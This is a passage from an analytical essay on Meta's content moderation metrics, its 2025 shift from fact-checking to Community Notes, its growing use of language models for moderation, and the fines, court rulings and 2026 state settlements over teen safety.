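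The averages are harder to interpret. At a prevalence of 0.05%, someone who saw 200 posts a day would come across hate speech about once every ten days. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, calculated from Facebook's first hate speech figure that there could be as many as 10 billion views of hate speech a week. Facebook told Fortune (2020) that people shouldn't use the figure to make assumptions about the average user's experience. That warning is reasonable, because a few users may see a great deal of hate speech while most see none, but it is hard to reconcile with Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022), which called prevalence the best answer to the question "How safe is the platform?"

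A worldwide average can also hide a crisis in one country, particularly where moderators don't know the language, as in Myanmar. *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Plumb, 2019) says that outside experts appointed by Facebook judged its measures reasonable but recommended regional breakdowns. The experts also wanted Facebook to publish how accurate its enforcement was. Meta released its first worldwide accuracy figures in December 2025, more than six years later.

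Prevalence also counts every view of violating content equally, so a view of a crude insult counts as much as a view of a call to burn down a village if both break the same rule. In 2018 Schultz defined the total impact of bad content as its views multiplied by the harm per view, but admitted that Facebook couldn't quantify that harm.

The largest weakness is that Meta writes the rules and labels the sample. In late 2025 the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better training for reviewers and changes in how they worked. A change in labelling had raised the figure by about half, a percentage change as large as the fall in hate speech that Rosen celebrated. The earlier fall may still have been real, but outsiders who see only the published figure can't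 tell whether a change reflects what people saw or how reviewers labelled it.

Meta hired the accounting firm EY to audit its figures for the last quarter of 2021, and EY concluded that they were fairly stated in all material respects. EY checked the calculation, but in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) it gave no opinion on whether Meta had identified or labelled rule-breaking content correctly, and those labels were the main source of doubt about the figures.

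The audited figures also left out the prevalence of child sexual exploitation on Facebook, one of the most serious categories. Meta reported acting on 19.8 million items, with a proactive rate of 99%, so readers had only the measure that Rosen had told them not to rely on.

### The New Mexico court's finding

In August 2026, after a trial, a judge in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that Meta's enforcement reports were not enough to inform the public about the risks to young users or to correct Meta's misrepresentations about its platforms. The court did not find that Meta had miscalculated the numbers in the reports.

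Few users would ever come across the reports, which was part of the problem. Demonstrations at the trial confirmed that Meta's home page had no direct link to the site that holds them. In the app, users had to open a menu, then a help page, then the community guidelines, and nothing pointed them to the reports when they signed up. Someone who knows the reports exist can easily reach them in three taps, but most parents probably don't know about them.

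The judge also cited Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness on reducing harm from social media. Lubin testified that the reports measure how well Meta complies with its own ability to detect problems, not how common the problems are. That describes the proactive rate well but is less fair to prevalence, because Meta's sample includes content that its systems never detected. I still find Lubin persuasive in concluding that a teenager couldn't use the reports to learn the real risk of encountering sexual exploitation or material about suicide and eating disorders. Meta's audited figures combined users of all ages and gave the prevalence of content about suicide and self-injury only as "at most 0.05%".

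### Newer AI models in place of reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and depend less on outside companies for moderation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identifies the new tools as large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and names Accenture as one of the companies that have supplied human moderators.

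Meta's published early results are good. One system caught twice as much prohibited adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while Meta previously covered about 80 languages. Language models can take context into account much better than the classifiers of 2021, so large improvements are plausible.

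Meta described the reduction in mistakes without giving the original error rate. A 60% reduction would leave an error rate of 4% if reviewers had been wrong 10% of the time, but 20% if they had been wrong 50% of the time. Wide language coverage also doesn't guarantee that the software is equally accurate in every language.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to compare each system with its most experienced reviewers and adopt it only after it has consistently outperformed current methods. It also says people will still decide appeals over disabled accounts and handle reports to law enforcement. Evidence from New Mexico raises doubts about the last promise. Jonathan Talley, who commands the state justice department's unit on internet crimes against children, testified in May 2026 that officers needed a warrant to open about 75% of Meta's tips about child exploitation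 there, because nobody at Meta had reviewed them. He called most of the tips "junk". Skipping this review saves time for Meta's reviewers but adds work for investigators and judges.

The published error rates cover Meta's enforcement as a whole, not only the new models. They use a measure called precision:

precision = removals that were correct ÷ all removals

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of correct removals at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one removal in eleven on Facebook and one in twelve on Instagram was a mistake. When Meta introduced this measure, its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also reported that less than 0.1% of all content had been wrongly removed. That figure sounds far better because it counts mistakes as a share of everything people posted, nearly all of which Meta left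 up.

Precision doesn't count missed harm. A company can usually improve it by raising the threshold for removal and removing less, as the table of invented numbers above shows. Meta decided to remove less in January 2025. Social Media Today made a similar objection when the first precision figures came out. To judge the new models, outsiders would need both precision and the share of harmful content removed, for the same kind of content over the same period.

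Automation may also make prevalence figures less reliable. Meta reported that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement. In March it had said that it was also starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. If similar models remove content and label the sample used to measure prevalence, they may miss the same things, and a new coded insult could spread without raising the measured figure. Human reviewers could test for this by labelling part of the sample without seeing the models' labels.

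### What to ask of safety figures from an AI company

AI companies also choose which safety figures to publish. Suppose a company reports that its chatbot refused 99% of harmful requests in a test. That percentage covers only the requests its staff thought to include, so it is like a proactive rate. It may be accurate and still reveal little about the requests that get through in ordinary use, especially if users have found a kind of request that the testers didn't think of.

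Meta's moderation figures give little reason to expect it to invent numbers about its AI. It described its methods, published a log of corrections and paid for an audit. *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, an independent guide to the data, notes that no single law required the reports. Meta is more likely to publish a true figure with a denominator that makes it look good, while keeping a less flattering staff estimate inside the company. Any company that depends on public trust is tempted to do this, so this supports the incentives version of the argument from the record more than a judgment about Zuckerberg's character.

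An outside auditor would therefore need to check more than the arithmetic. For a chatbot, the auditor could draw a random sample of real conversations, with privacy protections, and have people who don't work for the company label the harmful answers. The company could also commit to its measures before it knows the results, and publish results under the old and new versions side by side when it changes a measure. Meta has published such a comparison once. Its *Corrections and adjustments* records that when it tightened its definition of the proactive rate in 2023, it released a comparison of the figures under both methods.

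## The January 2025 cuts to fact-checking and moderation

For years Meta had promoted how much harmful content its software caught. On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced in a video that the company would accept catching less of it in order to make fewer mistakes. Meta made six changes:

- It would stop paying outside organisations to fact-check posts in the United States, which it had done since 2016.
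- Community Notes, a system in which users write the corrections, would take their place.
- Its software would keep searching for illegal and severe violations, but for milder ones Meta would mostly wait for a user to report the post.
- The software would need more confidence that a post broke the rules before removing it.
- The rules on hateful conduct would allow more, on subjects such as immigration and gender.
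- People would see more political content in their feeds.

Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) says the company still removes falsehoods that are likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes.

### Zuckerberg's reasons and the timing

In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) said it was time "to get back to our roots around free expression". He complained that governments and established news media had pushed for more and more censorship, and that the fact-checkers were politically biased. *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that he also named "recent elections" as a catalyst.

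Meta announced the cuts 13 days before Donald Trump was to take office. *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) reported that Meta's executives had moved quickly since Trump's victory to repair their relations with conservatives. Good relations mattered a lot to Meta because the FTC was then trying to break it up.

The 2024 election explains the timing of the cuts better than Zuckerberg's convictions do. His convictions may explain why he wanted the cuts, since he had defended free expression in a speech at Georgetown University in 2019. But he kept the fact-checkers for five years after that speech.

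Meta did not consult its Oversight Board, a body of outside experts it set up to review its content decisions, about the changes, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US*. In April 2025 the board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for announcing them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without saying whether it had first assessed their effects on human rights. The board recommended steps for assessing the new hateful conduct rules. Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2025) lists the company's response as "assessing feasibility".

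### How Community Notes chooses a note

Meta adapted its system from the one on X. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, describes how it works:

1. A contributor writes a note on a public post and links to a source. Contributors must be adults with an account more than six months old, and Meta admits them at random from a waiting list.
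2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful or not helpful. Their feed gives priority to recent notes and to posts with many views.
3. An algorithm works out which contributors usually disagree with each other, using only their past ratings.
4. If enough people who usually disagree find the note helpful, Meta publishes it as a banner at the bottom of the post. Readers have to tap the banner to see the whole note.

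X has published its code, which predicts each rating with an equation of roughly this form:

predicted rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's general appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings so far. A note appears only if its general appeal is high enough. If only one side likes a note, most of its support comes from the last term, which doesn't help it get published. In the invented example below, 80 of the raters belong to one side and 20 to the other.

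| | Helpful, camp of 80 | Helpful, camp of 20 | Helpful, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| Note B | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Note A would win a simple vote, but the algorithm favours note B because both camps like it.

Under the fact-checking system, professional fact-checkers looked for claims that were timely, trending and consequential, and could rate a post false, altered or partly false. Meta then labelled the post, and could also show it to fewer people, stop recommending it and refuse to run it as an ad. Meta doesn't reduce the reach of a post that gets a community note or penalize the person who posted it, who can still earn money from it. But contributors can add notes to opinions and to politicians' posts, which Meta had exempted from fact-checking.

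A note can still reduce a post's reach if readers decide not to share the post. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) followed 40,078 posts on X for which someone had proposed a note in the spring of 2023. Posts spread less after a note appeared, but only 16.9% of the posts got a note that raters found helpful.

### How much the notes cover, and how fast

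Notes began to appear on American posts on Meta's platforms in the spring of 2025. Under the terms Poynter reported, Meta would stop adding new fact-check labels in the United States once notes appeared.

Community Notes started slowly. Social Media Today reported that by September, contributors had written about 15,000 notes and Meta had published 6% of them. That is about 900 notes, or five a day over six months. *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler drafted more than 65 notes in four months and got three published, according to Fox News.

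Mündges (2026), in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*, compares the 900 notes with about 35 million Facebook posts that Meta labelled in the European Union over a similar period. The comparison exaggerates the gap in human effort, because Meta's software can apply one fact-check to many copies of the same claim. But it does show how much less the notes covered at first, since readers see the labels however Meta applies them.

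Meta said in September 2026 that Community Notes had grown a great deal, with American contributors' notes now appearing on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks had. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* examined Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of them had a note, against 20.5% of the equivalent posts on X. Those without one included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

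Both figures could be right if contributors mostly correct posts that professionals wouldn't have chosen. AFP's choices aren't a perfect standard, since fact-checkers can also misjudge what matters. But false claims about vaccines can do harm, and more notes on other subjects don't make up for missing them. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time.

Little is known publicly about how quickly notes appear on Meta's apps. Meta told the Oversight Board the average time contributors took to agree, but only in confidence, so the board relied mostly on research about X. In one analysis, notes on X appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post. In another, X published 8.3% of proposed notes, with an average delay of 26 hours, while 87.7% were still waiting for more ratings. Professional fact-checkers can be slow too, but their ratings reduced a post's later reach.

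A shortage of raters may make the delays worse. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), people submitted 59% more notes on X in the first half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, while ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore grew by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). If Meta's contributors also prefer writing notes to rating them, more of their notes will wait in the queue.

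### Fewer wrongful removals

Meta's figures support its claim that it now makes fewer mistakes. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and estimated that one or two in ten removals may have been wrong. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It had switched off some of its least accurate automated systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75%.

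Social Media Today objects that removing less is enough to reduce mistakes. Their number is a product of two things:

wrongful removals = all removals × share of removals that are wrong

Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that Meta halved the amount of harmful content it removed automatically. If total removals in the United States also halved, that alone would halve the number of mistakes. To reduce mistakes by 75%, Meta would also have had to halve the share of removals that were wrong. So the drop in removals probably explains some of the reduction in mistakes, but not all of it.

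Meta still wrongly removed over 36.5 million items on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. That is more than half a million a day worldwide. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes people who lost their accounts by mistake and often could appeal only to another AI system.

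### More harmful posts

Prevalence stayed about level in most categories. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the sample |
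| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The latest figure is about three times the first, but the new labelling in the third quarter of 2025 makes that comparison unreliable. The early figures are better evidence. Meta blamed its efforts to reduce mistakes for part of the first rise and for the further increase in the second quarter. It then took steps to limit the damage. A company has little reason to invent an admission like this, so the policy very probably did expose people to more violent content.

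Bullying and harassment on Facebook also rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed this to a spike in March. It continued to hide bullying from teenagers without waiting for a report.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a much larger change in comments aimed at members of the US Congress. By its count, hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after the new policy, and bullying comments from 15,700 to 39,900. Threats against Trump rose from 800 to 1,900. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

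Neither side's numbers are conclusive. American politics was unusually heated in 2025, which could have increased abuse under any policy. Meta's prevalence figure counts only posts that break its current rules, so it leaves out posts that Meta used to call hateful but now allows. Prevalence could therefore have stayed level while people saw more of what the old rules had banned. Meta could check this by labeling a sample of recent posts under the 2024 rules.

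### Whether the change was justified

The best argument for the change is that wrongful removals also harm people, and the people affected are easy to overlook. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, welcomed Meta's admission about automated moderation mistakes (EFF, 2025). It pointed to reports that Meta had been heavily censoring LGBTQ+ content by mistake, and hoped the company would relax its restrictions for everyone, not just for people discussing disputed questions in American politics.

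There is also a good argument for the notes. Someone who distrusts professional fact-checkers may accept a correction that people from both sides found helpful. The Oversight Board cites research in which ordinary people's combined judgments were nearly as accurate as fact-checkers', and other research in which users considered notes more legitimate than generic warning labels. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) points out that volunteers can cover a wider range of posts than a small professional staff.

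But Community Notes are weakest on the most divisive falsehoods, because a note needs agreement from both sides and one side may refuse to call any correction helpful. Contributors also depend on professional fact-checkers, who are among the sources that published notes on X cite most often. If Meta's cuts leave fewer fact-checkers in business, contributors will have less to cite.

Meta's changes can be judged separately. It had good reason to switch off inaccurate software. Ending fact-checking did nothing to reduce wrongful removals, because a fact-checker's rating led to a label and less reach, not removal. Meta could have introduced community notes and kept the fact-checkers, which is what most people who commented to the Oversight Board wanted.

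### What Meta chose to adopt, it could choose to drop

No law required Meta to pay American fact-checkers or to remove posts that its software flagged as probably hateful, so Zuckerberg could end eight years of fact-checking without anyone's permission. This supports the version of the argument from the record that focuses on Meta's leaders, since a safeguard that depends on one man's approval can disappear when he changes his mind or the politics change.

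Fact-checking has lasted longer outside the United States, where Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers for 2026 at reduced funding. In its report for the second half of 2025 under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) wrote that, in line with its January 2025 announcement, it was still evaluating whether the practices it described would continue to apply.

In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries without showing the notes to the public. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America* quotes Meta's plan to look at "transitioning our third-party fact checking program" once it is confident in the notes. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) lists Nicaragua and Venezuela among the countries. Six months earlier, the Oversight Board had advised Meta to leave countries with repressive governments out of the first rollout until it could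 show that contributors' identities were safe. A private test doesn't go against that advice, but publishing notes in those countries without showing that contributors are protected would.

Being able to drop a safeguard isn't always bad. A law fixing Meta's removal thresholds at their 2024 level would also have preserved the mistaken removals they caused. American legislators would struggle to pass such a law anyway, because the First Amendment limits their power over what platforms publish. They have more room to require safety tests of AI models, so Meta's voluntary framework for AI risk could become mandatory.

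Even without a law, a company can make its promises harder to abandon by committing to consult outsiders and publish an assessment before it weakens a safeguard. Meta instead announced its decision in January 2025 and did not publish figures on the effects until the end of May.

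## What fines, orders and verdicts required of Meta, and what changed

Meta could drop its American fact-checkers at will, but it can be penalized for abandoning duties set by a consent order or court judgment. Regulators began imposing such duties in 2012, though the accompanying fines did little to change Meta's conduct. Lawsuits and specific orders changed more, especially for teenagers, but often years after Meta's own staff had recommended the same changes.

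### The 2012 order and how Facebook broke it

The FTC's first order against Facebook took effect in August 2012. It settled a complaint that the company had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly shared it or made it public. The order carried no fine because the FTC generally can't seek one for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the order.

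For 20 years, Facebook had to describe its privacy practices truthfully and get users' express consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed. It also had to run a privacy programme and have an outside firm assess it every two years.

In July 2019 the US Department of Justice, acting for the FTC, alleged that Facebook had broken the order. The main charge was that its settings misled users about how much data their friends' apps could collect. The complaint also alleged that Facebook had enforced its rules on developers unevenly, partly according to how much money they brought in, and had misled tens of millions of users about facial recognition. A separate charge, under the general law against deception, was that Facebook took phone numbers people had provided to secure their accounts and used them for advertising.

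The outside assessments had failed to identify problems with Facebook's privacy controls. The accounting firm PwC concluded that the controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period, in December 2015, that Aleksandr Kogan had passed user data to Cambridge Analytica.

### The $5 billion penalty and the 2019 order

Facebook settled for $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty that any regulator had imposed at the time. It also accepted a stricter 20-year order:

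- A committee of independent directors oversees privacy.
- Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must regularly certify that it is complying. A false certification can bring civil or criminal penalties.
- Before launching or changing a product that uses personal data, staff must assess the privacy risks and record how they will limit them.
- An outside assessor, whom the FTC must approve, has to do its own testing instead of relying mainly on what managers claim.

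The FTC approved the settlement with Facebook by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra objected that it did not change Facebook's advertising incentives and protected executives from claims over past breaches. Rebecca Slaughter, the other dissenter, would have taken Facebook and Zuckerberg to court. The majority replied that a judge was unlikely to award as much as Facebook had agreed to. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020.

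Both sides were partly right. The majority got changes that a trial might not have produced, and got them sooner. But the order mostly regulates how Facebook makes decisions about privacy, so the company can still launch a product that collects a lot of data if staff document the risk and choose safeguards that appear reasonable.

Facebook also paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle the charge that it had misled investors about the misuse of user data. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

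Shareholders then sued Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders in Delaware, seeking about $8 billion for the company. They alleged that the board had overpaid the FTC to keep Zuckerberg from being held personally responsible. The trial began in July 2025, and the two sides settled for $190 million on its second day, so the court never ruled on that allegation.

### What happened to the privacy order

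In May 2023 the FTC said Facebook had broken its privacy promises again. The new assessor had found gaps in the company's privacy programme. The FTC also alleged that Facebook had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on Messenger Kids, a chat app for children under 13.

The FTC proposed banning Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, and barring it from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme was adequate. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and asked the courts to halt the process. Judges refused, but more than two years after the proposal the FTC had still not reached a final decision, and a threat left unresolved for that long gives a company little reason to act.

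Meta said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019. That suggests the order led to a large compliance operation, although spending doesn't measure how well Meta protects people's data.

Software now does part of that work. In May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents that described a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's product risk reviews. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision, which lists the risks the AI has identified and the conditions for launch. Previously, teams needed approval from human reviewers. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex issues, but the documents showed it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, telling staff that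 automation had reduced the need for manual reviews.

Automation could improve routine reviews, since software applies the same rules every time and a human reviewer with too many cases may miss things. But the software depends on answers from the product team, which can't report risks it hasn't noticed and, when in a hurry, has a reason to describe its product as harmless. An assessor could test for this by giving experienced reviewers a random sample of automated approvals and counting the serious risks the software missed.

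### The New Mexico jury

New Mexico's case against Meta had two parts, each with a different legal test. In the first, a jury found in March 2026 that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act through what it told young users, or failed to tell them, about the risks of its platforms.

To count the violations, jurors estimated how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty for each:

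75,000 violations × $5,000 = $375 million

About 180,000 people aged 13 to 17 used Instagram in New Mexico in an average month between 2018 and 2024, according to the state's First Judicial District Court. The jury's figure of 75,000 is about 42% of that, though many more teenagers will have used the app at some point as younger ones replaced older ones. The verdict is a finding about deception, so the jury didn't have to decide how many of the 75,000 became depressed or met a predator.

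### The public nuisance ruling

The second part went to a judge, Bryan Biedscheid, who had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. To win an order on Meta's future conduct, the state also had to show that harm was already happening or highly probable.

Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court could make the owner stop the pollution and clean it up but couldn't demolish the factory. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta. In his version, the platforms are the factory, posts and ads are its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation are the pollution. The harm was public because it reached schools, hospitals and the police. He treated the jury's verdict as further evidence that Meta had acted unreasonably.

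In August 2026 Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, on top of the jury's penalty. The fund includes $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The state had proposed a 15-year plan, but he limited the fund to five years and reduced the amount because other companies' apps had contributed to the harm.

He also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram for users in New Mexico. Meta must:

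- limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month across the two apps
- hide like counts from them unless a parent agrees to show them
- stop recommending their accounts to adults they aren't connected with
- disable an adult's accounts after a single case of child sexual exploitation
- have a person review every report of new child abuse images before sending it on to the authorities.

The rule on exploitation differs sharply from the 17-strike policy that Instagram's former head of safety described. The order also covers sexualised conversations with Meta's chatbots.

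Biedscheid refused several of the state's largest requests. Although he found that ranking for engagement harmed teenagers, he ordered no change to the ranking algorithms, autoplay or infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts as the user scrolls. He reasoned that changing how Meta presents posts could conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230, and that restricting Meta alone might just send teenagers to its rivals. He also rejected the state's proposal for an outside monitor because he thought it would let the monitor invent the standards as well as check whether Meta met them. Instead, Meta must file a public progress report twice a year.

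The judge wrote that he was largely adopting Meta's own proposals on problematic use and requiring the company to keep them in place. He called Meta's proposed age checks "far from ideal or sufficient", but thought that federal children's privacy law prevented him from ordering better ones. So although the ruling was a serious legal defeat for Meta, it did not require the company to change the central part of its product.

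Meta said after the jury's verdict that it would appeal. The judge's five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, so an appeal can delay the changes but can't use up any of the five years.

### The Los Angeles verdict

A young woman in Los Angeles sued Meta and YouTube over harm she blamed on compulsive use of their apps since childhood. Her case was a bellwether, tried first to guide the settlement of many similar cases. In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded her a total of $6 million.

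To win, she had to show that the companies' carelessness was a substantial factor in her harm. Half of the award was punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard than in most civil claims. The verdict is therefore strong evidence that jurors thought the companies had behaved badly towards her, but weak evidence about teenagers in general, because the jury considered one person's history. The case is under appeal.

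In October 2026 Meta settled another individual's case, so those claims remain unproven.

### How much Meta will pay the states, and which states

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with most American states, about a week after their trial began. Reports of the deal give different totals, mainly because some include money that Meta may never have to pay. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) works through the payment schedule:

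| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed instalments | $11.66 billion |
| Ten instalments that depend on Meta's rivals | $5.02 billion |
| The states' investigation and legal costs | $0.075 billion |
| State claims over Cambridge Analytica | $0.459 billion |
| Maximum total | $17.21 billion |

Without the conditional instalments, the total is $12.19 billion. Meta announced about $18 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, which accounts for most of the difference.

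The counts of states can be reconciled in a similar way. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, 51 jurisdictions in total. The missing states are Florida, New Mexico and Texas. Bansal and Hendrix count 52 attorneys general, which would fit if they included Texas. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* mentions only 29 states, probably those whose claims were before the federal court. Each of the others needs its own judgment before Meta starts paying it.

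Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement within hours, Michigan Public (2026) reported, though some of the states' announcements describe it as still awaiting a judge's decision. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* that the deal ended a trial at which Zuckerberg might have had to testify. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability. Individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits.

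### What Meta must change for teenagers

The main limit for users under 18 is two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards it. Meta must also block most of both apps from midnight to 6 a.m., silence most notifications at night and during school hours, and interrupt long sessions with pauses. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

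Maryland calls the two-hour daily limit a "hard cap", but a parent can lift it. Teenagers can't lift it themselves, so it is much stronger than the optional reminders Meta introduced in 2021. It allows about 60 hours a month, which looks stricter than New Mexico's limit of 90, although the settlement excludes some kinds of use. Because New Mexico's limit is monthly, a teenager there could spend nine hours a day on the apps for ten days before reaching it.

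These protections depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager, and many teenagers have registered as adults. Within a year, any outside company's age-checking method that Meta uses must mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. The limits for Meta's own methods start at 7% and 14% and tighten a year later. If Meta hasn't assessed a new user's age within 14 days, it must apply the teenage settings. These targets may matter more than the size of the payment, because an auditor can measure whether Meta meets them.

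Meta and the states choose the auditor together, and the auditor can question staff and examine raw data and internal documents. The auditor's recommendations don't bind Meta, but if the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit of people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. New Mexico has no monitor but gets public reports. A better arrangement would give an auditor the same access and make the reports public.

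Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that the settlement leaves infinite scroll in place. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, objected that it relies too much on parents. She has a point, since children with the least attentive parents may need the limits most. But those parents are less likely to lift the limits, so strict defaults should still help many of their children.

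### Why $5 billion depends on other companies

If TikTok, Snap and YouTube all accept equivalent duties, with outside audits, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour per app and its night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta owes the conditional $5 billion only if the rivals also take on comparable payments to the states.

This gives Meta a financial reason to hope that its rivals refuse, yet it has publicly urged them to join. Its chief legal officer said that the framework "will only work if all our peers join us". This is probably because losing teenagers to less restricted apps could cost Meta more than $5 billion over time. Judge Biedscheid had the same worry about teenagers switching apps when he refused to restrict infinite scroll on Meta's apps alone. This gives some support to the version of the argument from the record that rests on incentives, because it suggests that competition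 makes it expensive for any one company to protect teenagers.

### How large the penalties were

The table compares each penalty with the company's revenue in the year before it was announced.

| Action | Amount | Share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2019 | $5 billion | 9% |
| SEC, 2019 | $100 million | 0.2% |
| New Mexico jury, 2026 | $375 million | 0.2% |
| New Mexico fund, 2026 | $567 million | 0.3% |
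| Los Angeles verdict, 2026, including YouTube's share | $6 million | 0.003% |
| Multistate settlement, 2026, guaranteed part | $12.19 billion | 6% |

The last figure overstates the settlement's burden on Meta. The company will pay the guaranteed amount over more than eight years, in instalments of about $1.17 billion, each equal to roughly two days of its 2025 revenue. It expects to record a cost of about $10 billion, close to what the guaranteed payments are worth today at 5% interest. The agreement classes at least half of the money as restitution and remediation, which companies can generally deduct from taxable income.

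By going to trial, New Mexico won far more per resident than California will get. Its two awards come to $942 million, or about $450 for each of its 2.1 million residents. California, with about 39 million people, will get between $39 and $56 per resident. At New Mexico's rate, the country would have received around $150 billion. The comparison is rough, because New Mexico's case also covered sexual exploitation and a higher court may reduce the awards. But Meta probably paid the other states much less than it would have owed if they had all won.

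A penalty deters a company if the expected cost of breaking the law is greater than the gain:

expected cost = chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

If a practice brings in $10 billion and has a one-in-three chance of leading to a $17 billion penalty, the expected penalty is about $5.7 billion, so the practice is still profitable. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside Meta can calculate the real gain from keeping teenagers on its apps. Delay weakens deterrence further. Kogan collected his data in 2014, the FTC's penalty came in 2019, and many states settled their claims about it only in 2026. By then, the executives who made the original decisions may have left, and the company has had years to use the profits.

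Investors didn't seem alarmed in 2019. Facebook's share price rose when news of the $5 billion penalty broke, probably because they had expected worse.

### Whether enforcement changed Meta's conduct

The 2012 order is the clearest failure. It dealt directly with sharing data against users' wishes, but Facebook let apps keep collecting data about users' friends for years after it took effect. Critics who say that penalties never change Meta's behaviour have good evidence in this case, although the order did not include a fine.

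The end of outsiders' access to data through people's friends isn't good evidence that enforcement worked, either. When Meta agreed to pay $725 million to settle a private lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica, the users' lawyers told the court that it had ended this access, Fortune (2023) reported. But Facebook had decided on the change in 2013 and closed most of the access in 2015, before the scandal became public.

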